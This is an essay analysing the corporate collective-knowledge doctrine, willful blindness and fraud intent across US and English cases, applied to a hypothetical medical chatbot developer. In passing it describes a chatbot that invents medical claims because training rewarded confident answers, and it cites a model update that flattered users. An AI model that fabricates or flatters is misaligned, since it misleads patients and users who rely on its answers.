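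The bank first argued that the rules gave no fair warning that several small checks could make up one reportable transaction. The First Circuit disagreed, because the rules defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash and McDonough had received all his cash at once.

To prove willfulness, prosecutors had to show that the bank knew of its duty to report and specifically intended to violate it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job. She added that if Employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, Employee B another and Employee C a third, "the bank knows them all".

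The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not know something merely because two departments hold different halves of the information.

The First Circuit answered that companies divide knowledge when they divide work, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts. It did not matter whether the employees handling one part knew what the others were doing. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because the bank had the compartmentalized structure common to all large corporations.

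This answers only part of the objection, by explaining why knowledge divided among employees can belong to the company. It doesn't distinguish a company that communicates badly from one that breaks the law on purpose. That required a separate instruction on willfulness, under which the jury had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

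The instruction about A, B and C was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It let the jury add together what different employees knew about a legal duty. The jury did not need to add together facts about the withdrawals, because the teller who served McDonough saw all the checks and handed over all the cash. The judge did not tell the jury to combine several people's innocent thoughts into an intention to break the law.

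### Whether the bank's conviction needed the doctrine

Prosecutors had considerable evidence about particular employees. The bank had made head tellers and branch managers primarily responsible for these reports. Two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and what the bank's filing obligations were. In May 1983 the bank had sent every head teller and branch manager a memo saying that multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day were reportable, and an auditor had discussed this with both women. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because McDonough was "a good customer".

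If the jury believed Wong, Murphy had both the knowledge and the intent, and respondeat superior was enough to convict the bank. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), three lawyers at Covington & Burling, read the case this way. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, they conclude that the First Circuit seems to have relied on the head teller's willfulness, despite its long discussion of collective knowledge.

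That reading is plausible for one withdrawal but less so for the other 30. Wong described a deliberate choice on a single occasion. Murphy and Orlandella were acquitted of aiding and abetting the failure to report, and McDonough was acquitted of all charges. The First Circuit also relied on evidence about the branch as a whole. Employees found the withdrawals unusual, speculated that McDonough was a bookie, and suspected that he was arranging his checks to avoid a report. The court said the jury could find flagrant indifference in the failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether this one combined what different employees knew.

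### Why intent has not added up in the same way

The disagreement since 1987 has mostly been about whether what a company knows can also establish what it intends. Nyquist and colleagues illustrate the question with two employees of a government contractor. One certifies to an agency that the company has no conflict of interest. The other knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows that it filed the certificate and knows the facts that make it false. A theory of "collective intent" would add that the company therefore lied, although neither employee did.

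A federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania rejected that step in *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990). A jury had convicted the bank of conspiring to defraud the United States through false reports of cash transactions. An undercover agent had deposited $81,695 from a suitcase. The middleman who introduced the agent testified that the bank's chairman, Vinko Mir, had let him take the report forms home and fill them in. The jury acquitted Mir. The bank argued that the government had tried to prove only Mir's criminal intent, so no one's intent was left to attribute to the bank.

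In a footnote, the judge accepted that employees' knowledge can be added together, but wrote that specific intent "cannot be aggregated similarly". The verdict could stand only if the jury could reasonably have found that at least one agent of the bank intended to join the conspiracy. The judge found enough evidence against each of three other employees and against Mir, whose acquittal didn't settle the matter because juries sometimes acquit out of leniency. By the same logic, Murphy's acquittal did not stop the First Circuit from relying on what she had done. The acceptance of collective knowledge in *LBS Bank* carries little weight as precedent because the result didn't depend on it.

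Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, faced a broader theory when it was prosecuted for knowing and willful violations of the Pipeline Safety Act. A prosecutor told the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, that it could charge the company based on "the actions of all of its employees", without finding any one of them guilty. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees to prove willfulness. The court refused in December 2015. It said that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information, and that jurors could consider whether employees had together known of a legal duty and disregarded it.

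The ruling meant that the grand jury instruction was not bad enough to end the case, because a court reviewing a grand jury's work can dismiss charges only for an error that harmed the defendant. Some commentators nevertheless took the ruling as approval of collective intent. When the same court instructed the trial jury in July 2016, it used a narrower rule, under which the jury could find PG&E willful only if a particular employee had acted willfully. The trial instruction is the better guide to what prosecutors must prove, because the jury used it to decide guilt.

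In April 2016, the same federal district court considered a similar complaint from FedEx, which was accused of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. FedEx argued that the grand jury had heard a theory of "collective mens rea". The court refused to dismiss the charges because FedEx had not shown that the grand jury instructions concerned collective intent rather than collective knowledge, and had cited no authority casting doubt on either. Nyquist and colleagues point out that even the prosecutors had treated the instructions as covering only knowledge, which meant the government was defending the modest version of the doctrine.

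### The conditions under which aggregation has worked

Nyquist and colleagues find three features in the older cases that the PG&E ruling relied on. The company had an affirmative duty under a regulation. The courts read "willfully" to require less than an intent to break the law, such as reckless disregard or plain indifference. And the facts suggested deliberate disregard of the rule rather than an innocent or careless mistake.

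Asking what an institution knew makes more sense when the institution itself owed the duty. The law requires the bank to file the report, and the bank can fail to do so even if every employee reasonably assumes that somebody else is responsible. When the report is never filed, there is no speaker whose belief a court can examine, as there is with a false statement.

*Bank of New England* fits the second condition awkwardly. The trial judge told the jury that willfulness meant a "bad purpose" to violate the law, but then allowed it to find willfulness through flagrant indifference, a less demanding standard. Defense lawyers emphasize the first instruction and prosecutors the second.

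The successful cases have relied heavily on evidence that the company disregarded warning signs. Sawyer Transport had a warning from a government employee, T.I.M.E.-D.C. had a union grievance, and the Bank of New England had staff who suspected what McDonough was doing. None of these cases involved only blameless employees who each knew a fragment of the facts and had no reason to ask questions.

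### Whether the doctrine is real

Critics base their case on that pattern. In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broad version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story". They argued that *Bank of New England* and its predecessors implicitly required the company to have been willfully blind, meaning that it deliberately avoided confirming what it strongly suspected. On this view, courts have talked about adding up innocent knowledge but have not convicted anyone on that basis. Critics also object that Congress wrote "knowingly" and "willfully" into statutes to protect people who make honest mistakes, and that a company made up of such people would lose that protection if courts did convict on that basis. Nyquist and colleagues observe that the required mental element would then be lower for companies than for individuals charged with the same crime.

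Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay by a law student at the University of Chicago, gives an example of how far the broad version could reach. An employee of a tax preparation firm submits a return without knowing that it contains false information. A colleague knew about the false information but was out sick that day. If a court adds together what the two employees knew, the firm knowingly filed a false return.

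Defenders reply that without the doctrine, managers could divide the work so that no employee knew enough to be guilty, and the company would keep the proceeds. Elliott takes this concern seriously and presents *Bank of New England* as an example, but misdescribes the case. In Elliott's account, the customer went to a different teller for each transaction so that none of them saw the total. According to the court's opinion, the customer, McDonough, always went to one teller, who saw everything. The leading case for the doctrine is therefore a poor example of the problem that is supposed to justify it.

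The defenders' argument also has a gap, because if managers divide knowledge on purpose, a prosecutor can already pursue the company through whoever made that decision or through willful blindness. Collective knowledge is needed most when nobody arranged the division, which is when the objection about innocent mistakes is strongest. The best reply is that a deliberate division is hard to prove. A prosecutor may suspect that a company separated two departments to keep one of them ignorant, but the people who approved the reorganization will always have a legitimate purpose to cite as well. Adding the departments' knowledge together spares the prosecutor from having to prove why the company separated them.

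Elliott proposes that courts ask whether a company had built procedures that enabled it to collect and act on the information the law required it to have, instead of examining individuals' states of mind. The tax firm would avoid liability if the false return went against both its policies and its usual practice.

A federal appeals court has approved a jury instruction based on the doctrine, so "myth" is too strong a word for it. Elliott reports that most federal appeals courts have adopted the doctrine but that courts rarely apply it, while Nyquist and colleagues describe its acceptance as far from universal, particularly in civil cases. The critics are more convincing when they say that it has seldom, if ever, made the difference between conviction and acquittal in a published case. But an instruction can also influence a jury's deliberations or a company's settlement talks without any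 published opinion showing that it did.

### The Justice Department's position in 2025

Federal prosecutors said in 2025 that they would rely on the doctrine less. In the Justice Department's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025), a June 9 memo on the US law against bribing foreign officials, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to focus on individuals' criminal misconduct and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures".

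The day after the memo, Matthew Galeotti, head of the department's Criminal Division, told a conference that it directed prosecutors to focus on specific misconduct by individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories" (*Head of Justice Department’s Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). The memo itself does not mention collective knowledge. Galeotti also said that defense lawyers had often made the same argument. He made these remarks while discussing foreign bribery, before he turned to other white-collar crime.

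In December both officials spoke more broadly. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA, White Collar Enforcement* (2025) reports that Galeotti said it may be improper to charge an organization based on knowledge diffused across many employees. *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (Jauregui, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Blanche said the next day that prosecutors should seek to resolve a criminal case against a company only when they can identify at least one culpable individual whose conduct can fairly count as the company's. When the Justice Department released its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases in March 2026, Blanche again spoke of holding "the individual wrongdoers" accountable.

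These statements guide prosecutors' choices but don't change the case law. By its own terms, the June memo creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company charged on a collective knowledge theory could not get the case dismissed by citing it. Galeotti acknowledged that there may be exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues warn that a later administration could reverse the policy while old conduct is still open to prosecution. They also advise companies not to appear to exploit divisions between departments, because prosecutors may see the divisions as deliberate. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private claimants.

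### What the example developer would know

The doctrine's effect on the developer of the medical chatbot depends on what duty the developer owes. Suppose 60 support workers each received five of the 300 complaints about wrong answers. The table includes the hypothetical duty to report an error rate above 1% and two others that a legislature might create for medical chatbots.

| Duty to a regulator | Who has the relevant knowledge | What adding it together contributes |
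|---|---|---|
| Report an error rate above 1% | The evaluation team | Nothing, since one team already knows the rate |
| Report once users have made 100 complaints about wrong answers | 60 support workers | The total of 300, which no single worker knows |
| Report a training method that causes false medical answers to reach users | The training, evaluation and support teams | A likely cause, an error rate of 2% and signs that users are affected |

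The complaints duty is the closest match to Employees A, B and C. Each worker has seen only one-twentieth of the complaints needed to trigger the duty and has no reason to think the threshold has been reached, but the company has received three times the threshold. The company's lawyer might also be the only person there who has read the reporting law, and might never have seen a complaint. The lawyer's knowledge of the duty would be added to the workers' knowledge of the complaints, since *Bank of New England* allowed employees' knowledge of the law to be combined and *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* did the same with facts.

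The duty to report a harmful training method is harder to establish this way, because someone has to infer from the combined facts that rewarding confident answers leads the model to invent drug interactions. A court following *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* would ask whether one person with all three teams' information would have reached that conclusion. That person probably would have, though an expert for the developer could argue that the errors have other causes. Adding knowledge together is least reliable when the conclusion is obvious only in hindsight. The answer is less clear, for example, for OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Someone who knew both the testers' doubts and the engineers' changes might have predicted the flattery, or might have launched the update anyway.

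A criminal case would require more than proof of knowledge. If the statute punished willful failures to report, and courts read "willful" to include plain indifference, a prosecutor would look for a warning that the developer ignored. Suppose a support supervisor writes to the head of product on March 1 that complaints about drug interactions seem to be piling up and that someone should count them, but nobody replies or counts them. That email would be evidence of indifference, as the union's grievance was in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* Without it, the developer would have a good argument that 60 people each did an ordinary job and that the company was at worst careless. If the statute required a specific intent to break the law, an instruction like the one at PG&E's trial would require prosecutors to find a particular employee who acted willfully.

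Companies owe fewer duties to users. US courts sometimes require a seller who learns that an earlier statement was untrue to correct it before the buyer commits to the purchase. If a court combines the marketing writer's knowledge of the advertisement with the evaluators' knowledge of the error rate, the company knows that its advertisement is wrong and that new customers are still reading it. But a customer who sues over the failure to correct it is usually suing for fraud, and must then prove that the company had a guilty state of mind as well as knowledge of the facts.

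## Why courts resist assembling fraudulent intent from scattered knowledge

If one employee of the medical chatbot's developer had known both the wording of the advertisement and the 2% error rate, a court could infer a guilty state of mind from the decision to publish, because that person would have had a chance to notice the conflict. But no employee knew both. Combining what different employees knew gives the company all the information it needed to notice the conflict, but nobody actually noticed it and then chose to publish anyway. Most courts therefore refuse to combine employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty one, even where they allow claimants to combine the facts those employees knew.

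### Two innocent people and a bungalow

English judges considered this problem in a dispute over a newly decorated bungalow that a married couple bought for £2,400 in 1949. An estate agent named Skinner had told them that any building society (a mortgage lender) would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks appeared soon after they moved in. The building had already sunk four times, and the trial judge thought it was worth too little to secure any loan. The seller, Strain, knew the facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he had not authorized the statement and did not know Skinner was making it.

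The couple argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's words together amounted to fraud. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had written an article on this problem before he became a judge. He distinguished a "fraudulent division", where a seller keeps his agent ignorant in the hope that the agent will say something false, from an "innocent division", where the seller leaves the agent ignorant inadvertently. A seller is liable for a fraudulent division. Devlin disbelieved some of Strain's evidence but acquitted him of fraud "with reservations".

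Devlin's trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain* explains why knowledge innocently divided between people cannot amount to deceit. In a loose sense, a man knows a fact once he has been told it and has "pigeon-holed" it in his brain, but deceit requires him to be fully conscious of it. Strain could have recited the bungalow's history if asked, but he was not thinking of it as contradicting Skinner's sales talk, because he had not heard it. Knowledge pooled from several employees falls short for the same reason, since the company has each fact on file but nobody is conscious of the contradiction.

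The Court of Appeal agreed in *Armstrong v. Strain* (Singleton, Birkett and Romer, 1952). It had to address its own 1936 decision, in which one judge had said that it made no difference whether the principal or the agent had the guilty knowledge. Singleton and Birkett read that decision as resting on one particular agent's fraud. Birkett quoted with approval Devlin's conclusion that a court cannot add one innocent state of mind to another and get a dishonest one.

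Singleton also warned that if a company officer writes something untrue when many other officers know the truth, a court may well find that the writer did not believe it or was reckless. The court would be inferring one person's state of mind, not combining what different people knew. For example, if everyone in the developer's office talked about the 2% figure, a court might not believe a marketing writer who claimed never to have heard it.

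The couple recovered nothing, partly because English law at the time barred them from suing over a careless statement. English courts have allowed such suits in some relationships since 1963, so a claimant who cannot prove fraud may now still have a claim.

### One culpable mind

A New York federal court considered the same argument in a case about a publisher's mistake. Standard & Poor's sold loose-leaf summaries of the terms of corporate bonds. In 1985 its summary of some Pan American bonds seemed to say that if the airline called the bonds in for repayment between two specified dates, holders who then swapped them for shares would receive accrued interest. The bonds did not promise this. A Florida investment firm and two of its clients relied on the summary and claimed to have lost more than $265,000.

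The claimants in *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* had no evidence that anyone at Standard & Poor's knew its summary was wrong, so they argued recklessness. Two employees had allegedly told First Equity by telephone that Pan American would pay the interest, while other employees testified that they had understood it would not. The claimants said this proved that the company had no settled view of what its summary meant. Mukasey (1988) rejected the argument, accepting that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge but holding that it has a culpable state of mind only when a single individual has one. He cited an earlier case about an oil buyer whose accountants knew the price it had paid and whose lawyers knew the maximum price in the contract. The appeals court in that case had refused to treat the overpayment as knowing and voluntary.

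The trial judge in *First Equity* stated the rule clearly, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the appeal left the point open. Winter (1989), in *First Equity Corporation of Florida v. Standard & Poor's Corporation*, affirmed the result because readers could have checked the original bond documents. The appeals court held that a reader who skips that check bears the risk unless there is proof of a knowing misstatement.

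### Certificates that nobody checked

Two later cases arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Act does not require an intent to deceive, and it defines "knowingly" to include recklessness and deliberate ignorance. If scattered knowledge could ever substitute for a guilty mind, it should be able to under this Act.

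Edwin Harrison, suing on the government's behalf, alleged that a contractor had falsely certified to the Department of Energy that it had no organizational conflicts of interest. He won in the Fourth Circuit's *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003). As Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004) explains, it was enough that one employee knew the facts that made the certificate false, even without evidence that this employee knew that the government required a certificate or that the company had submitted one. The court worried that companies would otherwise set up separate offices that signed certificates and knew nothing else. It upheld a penalty of $195,000, or $7,500 for each of 26 invoices, although nobody had proved that the government lost any money.

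Westinghouse was liable even though one employee had the facts and the company's statement came from elsewhere, the same kind of division that defeated the bungalow's buyers. The cases differ because the Act requires knowledge of falsity, and one Westinghouse employee had all the facts that made the certificate false, so the court did not have to piece them together. In a footnote, it warned against a broader theory that would let claimants prove scienter from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who had never been in contact.

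Seven years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made that warning a holding. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material, and it repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, it was working for companies involved in recycling such material from a government site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that lobbied on the subject. SAIC said it had reasonably believed that the Oak Ridge work fell outside the Commission's authority.

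The trial judge told the jury to treat what all SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements. It awarded $78 for breach of contract. The False Claims Act award came to about $6.5 million after the judge tripled the damages and added penalties.

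Tatel (2010), in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. Tatel wrote that the instruction allowing jurors to "pool" employees' knowledge could have led them to hold SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the Commission's contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would in effect punish negligence or mistake. The government relied on *Bank of New England*, where the First Circuit had approved combining employees' knowledge so that companies could not escape liability by dividing it up. Tatel answered that Congress had already dealt with that danger by making reckless and deliberately ignorant contractors liable, so courts did not need to combine employees' knowledge as well.

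Some SAIC employees knew both about the company's duties to the Commission and about its other clients. Tatel also said that SAIC would be liable if the jury found that these employees knew, or recklessly failed to know, that the company was breaking a contract term that mattered to the government's decision to pay.

The two decisions could lead to different results for the example developer. Suppose it sells the chatbot to a federal hospital, and a salesperson who has never seen the test results certifies that fewer than 1% of answers contain an invented claim. An evaluator knows the rate is 2% but has never heard of the contract. The evaluator's knowledge is probably enough under *Westinghouse*, but it probably isn't under Tatel's reasoning, because the evaluator does not know that the company has broken a promise or that the promise matters to payment.

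### Whose mind counts when investors sue

The most detailed rules come from investors' claims under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law against securities fraud. A 1995 statute requires these investors to state specific facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter at the start of the case, usually before they can see the company's internal documents. A court can therefore dismiss a case before anyone testifies, depending on whose state of mind it attributes to the company.

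*Structural Scienter* (Erickson, 2024), a law review note, sorts the federal appeals courts into three groups. Some start from respondeat superior, some look to a defined set of people that includes senior managers, and the Second and Ninth Circuits have said they are open to "collective scienter", which does not require identifying a particular individual with fraudulent intent. As of 2024, neither circuit had relied on collective scienter to let a case proceed. Arnold & Porter's *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010) also found no appeals court that had upheld a claim based on the pooled knowledge of all a company's employees.

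In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit considered the state of mind of the officials who made or issued a company's statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it, but not what other employees knew. A Practising Law Institute handbook chapter argues that only the officials who made the statement should count, because the securities rule prohibits "making" an untrue statement.

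The Seventh Circuit's *Tellabs* decision (2008) addressed how a claimant can prove that someone at a company committed fraud without identifying that person. Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew enough about the company to recognize the falsehood would have had to approve such a dramatic announcement, so a court could infer fraud without a name. But Posner also recognized that an executive might unknowingly repeat a low-level employee's mistake in a speech, making a false statement without fraud. The General Motors example is better read as circumstantial evidence of at least one guilty official than as support for collective scienter, for which it is sometimes cited.

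The Sixth Circuit in *In re Omnicare* (2014) listed the people whose state of mind can help show that a company made a misstatement with fraudulent intent. The list covers whoever made the statement, anyone who authorized, prepared, reviewed or supplied information for it beforehand, and directors and senior managers who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterward. The court wanted to protect a company whose spokesman unknowingly said something that a colleague uninvolved in the statement knew was false, without rewarding executives who encouraged falsehoods and avoided hearing about them.

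*Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) tested how open the Second Circuit was to collective scienter, and the facts looked promising for the investor. *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (Hou, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) recounts that two companies had told shareholders that a surgical gown met certain quality standards. Three employees, including the president of one company's healthcare division, testified in a separate consumer case that the gown's problems were well known inside the companies. The jury there found that the companies had intentionally misled buyers.

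The investor's claim still failed. The Second Circuit said that the employees' attempts to raise the alarm were evidence against fraudulent intent on their part. They had warned "unidentified senior executives", and the complaint had no "connective tissue" between the employees and the statements to shareholders. Calling the gown a key product did not prove that top executives must have known about its defects. The consumer verdict did not prove intent to defraud investors either, because the people whose intentions mattered in selling gowns might not be those whose intentions mattered in addressing investors. The court accepted that a statement could be so dramatic that it implies collective scienter, but only in "exceedingly rare instances". Freshfields' *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal Heightening the Burden for Pleading Corporate Scienter* notes that the court gave no example of one,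 and suggests that a claimant could succeed by identifying particular senior officers who received warnings and ignored them.

Now suppose the example developer has public shareholders, the marketing writer repeats in the company's annual report that the chatbot is "reliable", and a court again treats the word as a false claim about accuracy.

| Rule | Result on the original facts | A change that could produce scienter |
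|---|---|---|
| *Southland* | None, since the writer believed the claim | An evaluator who knows the 2% figure suggests the word "reliable" |
| *Tellabs* | None, since an honest official might call a 2% error rate reliable | The report says the chatbot never invents anything, when half its answers do |
| *Omnicare* | None, unless a senior manager knew both the claim and the figure | The head of product learns the figure a week later and leaves the claim in place |
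| *Jackson* | None, since nothing connects the evaluators to the report | The complaint names an executive whom the evaluators warned before she approved the wording |

The developer wins under all four rules. Shareholders could object that its top executives must know how well the chatbot works because it is the company's only product. The court in *Jackson* rejected that argument when the plaintiff had nothing else to support it.

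### Two ways to reward ignorance

Erickson argues that the current rules create poor incentives. A company's structure helps determine who learns what and when. If that structure keeps bad news from the people who speak to investors, misleading statements become more likely, but no speaker has scienter. Managers choose the structure, so a rule based only on speakers' scienter gives them little reason to improve it.

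Tatel's opinion contains much of the reply. A fraud verdict carries penalties and a stigma that the law reserves for dishonest people. The contract award against SAIC was $78, but the total judgment was $6.5 million, which shows how much a finding of fraud can add. The problem is worse for large companies, because among thousands of employees, somebody probably knows a fact that contradicts almost any general statement the company makes. If courts pooled all that knowledge, they would treat almost every mistake by a large company as dishonest. Cahill Gordon (2020), a law firm writing about *Jackson*, likewise describes the claimant's task as separating a company's fraud from mismanagement by lower-level employees.

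Pooling would also give developers a reason to test less, because every test their evaluators run would add to what the company "knows" and could turn an innocent advertisement into a fraudulent one. The single-mind rule rewards a developer for failing to circulate its error rate. Rewarding it for never measuring the rate is arguably worse for users, since a company can still fix an error that its marketing staff haven't heard about.

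The existing rules also differ in how much they reward ignorance. *Southland* makes it risky to ask evaluators for help with an advertisement, because the state of mind of anyone who supplies information for it can be attributed to the company. This is a drawback because evaluators are the people most likely to catch a false claim. *Omnicare* has the same drawback but reduces the benefit of staying quiet, because a senior manager who later discovers the problem cannot safely ignore it. *Westinghouse* rewards ignorance least, because keeping the evaluator away from the certificate does not help the company.

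On balance, courts are right to define fraud so that the separate knowledge of innocent employees does not add up to fraudulent intent. Whether this leaves too much harm without a remedy depends on what other claims the injured parties can bring. The developer's customers may be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation. Its shareholders are in a weaker position, because section 10(b) requires more than carelessness.

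### Answers that nobody wrote

Under all these rules, a court starts with a statement and looks for the people behind it. No one wrote or reviewed the chatbot's 1,000 invented claims a day, so under most of the rules the search would end there. Under *Southland*, a court would have nobody's state of mind to examine unless it decided that the training team "supplied information" for every answer by choosing the training data. Even then, the team would not know what the chatbot had told a particular user. *Jackson* would require a connection between some employee and the answer.

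The *Tellabs* inference fails for chatbot answers because nobody checks them before users see them. The inference depends on a company checking its important announcements, so that an outrageous falsehood must have got past someone who knew better. If a chatbot told a user that aspirin cures diabetes, the absurdity of the answer would instead suggest that no human had read it.

*Omnicare* comes closer, because its list includes senior managers who tolerate a misrepresentation after it appears, whether or not anyone drafted it. Suppose the head of product learns that the chatbot keeps telling users about a nonexistent drug interaction, and decides not to fix it until the next release. From then on, an identifiable person knows of a specific falsehood and lets it continue. A court would still have to treat the chatbot's answers as the company's own statements. And because *Omnicare* concerned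 statements to investors, a customer could use it only by analogy.

*Westinghouse* would impose liability most broadly, and probably too broadly. If one employee's knowledge of the true facts is enough, even when that employee did not know of the statement, then a developer could be found to have lied knowingly whenever its chatbot says that two drugs interact and a pharmacist on its staff knows that they do not. A developer with enough experts on staff would be treated as knowing that most of its chatbot's errors were false. Tatel's reasoning avoids this result because the pharmacist does not know that the company has broken any promise.

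Fraud is much easier to establish when someone deliberately lies through the chatbot. The judges in *Armstrong* accepted that a principal is liable if he fraudulently uses an innocent agent to pass on a falsehood. If a sales director had engineers instruct the chatbot to tell users that a recalled drug was safe, the director would have both the knowledge and the intent that fraud requires, and the chatbot would only deliver the message, as a printed leaflet might.

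Even a negligence claim over the answers could meet resistance. The developer could cite the *First Equity* appeal, where the court protected a publisher whose work reached a wide public, could never be free of errors and was easy to check against the originals. A patient could reply that Standard & Poor's sold the same page to more than 7,500 subscribers, probably including many professionals, whereas the chatbot answered one person's question about their own medicines. The patient may also have no practical way to check the answer. The patient's argument seems better for a medical chatbot, though a developer whose product links each answer to a reliable source would have a stronger defense.

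A claimant could also look for the guilty mind in the decision to use the software. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* suggests that, for AI-written investor disclosures, the question may be whether using AI to draft them was reckless. Many courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a known or obvious danger of misleading people. In the developer's case, the claimant would need to find out whether the person who approved the chatbot's release had seen the 2% figure.

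## Deliberate ignorance and organizational indifference

An executive who expects a bad test result may try to avoid seeing it. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine could help a customer of the medical chatbot's developer if the manager who approved the word "reliable" had arranged not to hear about the 2% error rate.

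### The copied deep fryer

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool, and patented it in the US in 1991. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check the design against US patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the design infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling the fryers to Sunbeam.

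SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued Sunbeam. The Court still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because willful blindness was enough to meet the knowledge requirement. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

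Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. He still chose to copy an overseas model. Most damagingly, he had not told the lawyer that Pentalpha had copied SEB's design. The Court could think of no motive for this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that patent searches weren't easy.

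The lower court had used a looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of one but didn't.

Suppose an evaluator offers the developer's head of product a report on the chatbot's errors before the advertisement appears. If he is almost sure the report contradicts the advertisement and tells the evaluator not to send it, he is willfully blind. If he sees a serious chance that it does but approves the advertisement without reading the report because he is busy, he may be reckless. If the possibility never occurs to him but would have occurred to a careful manager, he is negligent.

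Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also suggested that blame may depend on someone's reasons for staying ignorant. A developer that forbids staff to read users' medical conversations will miss many errors, but it may have a good reason for the rule, such as protecting privacy. The majority's test doesn't mention motive directly, but a court could consider it by asking whether the developer acted in order to avoid learning about errors or merely accepted that it would miss some.

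### One executive or a whole structure

Pentalpha's willful blindness was easy to attribute to the company because its chief executive had avoided learning the facts. Under respondeat superior, a junior manager's willful blindness could also be attributed to the company, as long as the same manager made or approved the false statement.

Willful blindness is harder to judge when a company's structure keeps a damaging report from anyone who could act on it. The closest cases involve technology companies that tell their engineers not to read other companies' patents. Not knowing about a patent can save these companies money because willful infringement can increase the damages they owe.

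Trial judges have disagreed about these policies. In a 2019 case against the electronics maker HTC, a federal court in Texas allowed a claim of willful blindness to proceed. According to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* (2020), the court treated both creating and enforcing the policy as a deliberate effort to avoid learning of infringement. But the same court dismissed a claim over an alleged Motorola policy because nothing suggested that Motorola believed it was probably infringing. Another judge held that Intel's ban on reading outside patents was not enough to support such a claim, though the law firm JMBM (2019) notes that the patent owner could try again if it found more evidence.

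Patent Progress (2019), a blog on patent policy, criticized the HTC ruling, arguing that a company with no duty to search for patents does nothing deliberate by not searching. That argument is a good defense for a developer that never planned a test, but a weaker one for a developer that forbids its staff to run one, because imposing the ban is a deliberate act. Neglect alone is usually not enough to establish willful blindness. Kilpatrick Townsend, another law firm, describes a 2019 ruling that a defendant was not willfully blind when it ignored several emails offering to sell it patents.

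A policy can therefore be the deliberate action, but some person must still have believed that the hidden fact was highly probable. The HTC ruling doesn't remove that requirement, because it decided only that the claim could go forward.

In the SAIC case, the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to let jurors pool employees' knowledge but accepted a related theory. A contractor's structure can help prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if it keeps the contractor from discovering that its bills to the government are false. The court cited a 1986 Senate report about "ostrich-like" officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know. But Congress wanted contractors to have only a limited duty to inquire, and the court did not consider a communication failure alone to be enough.

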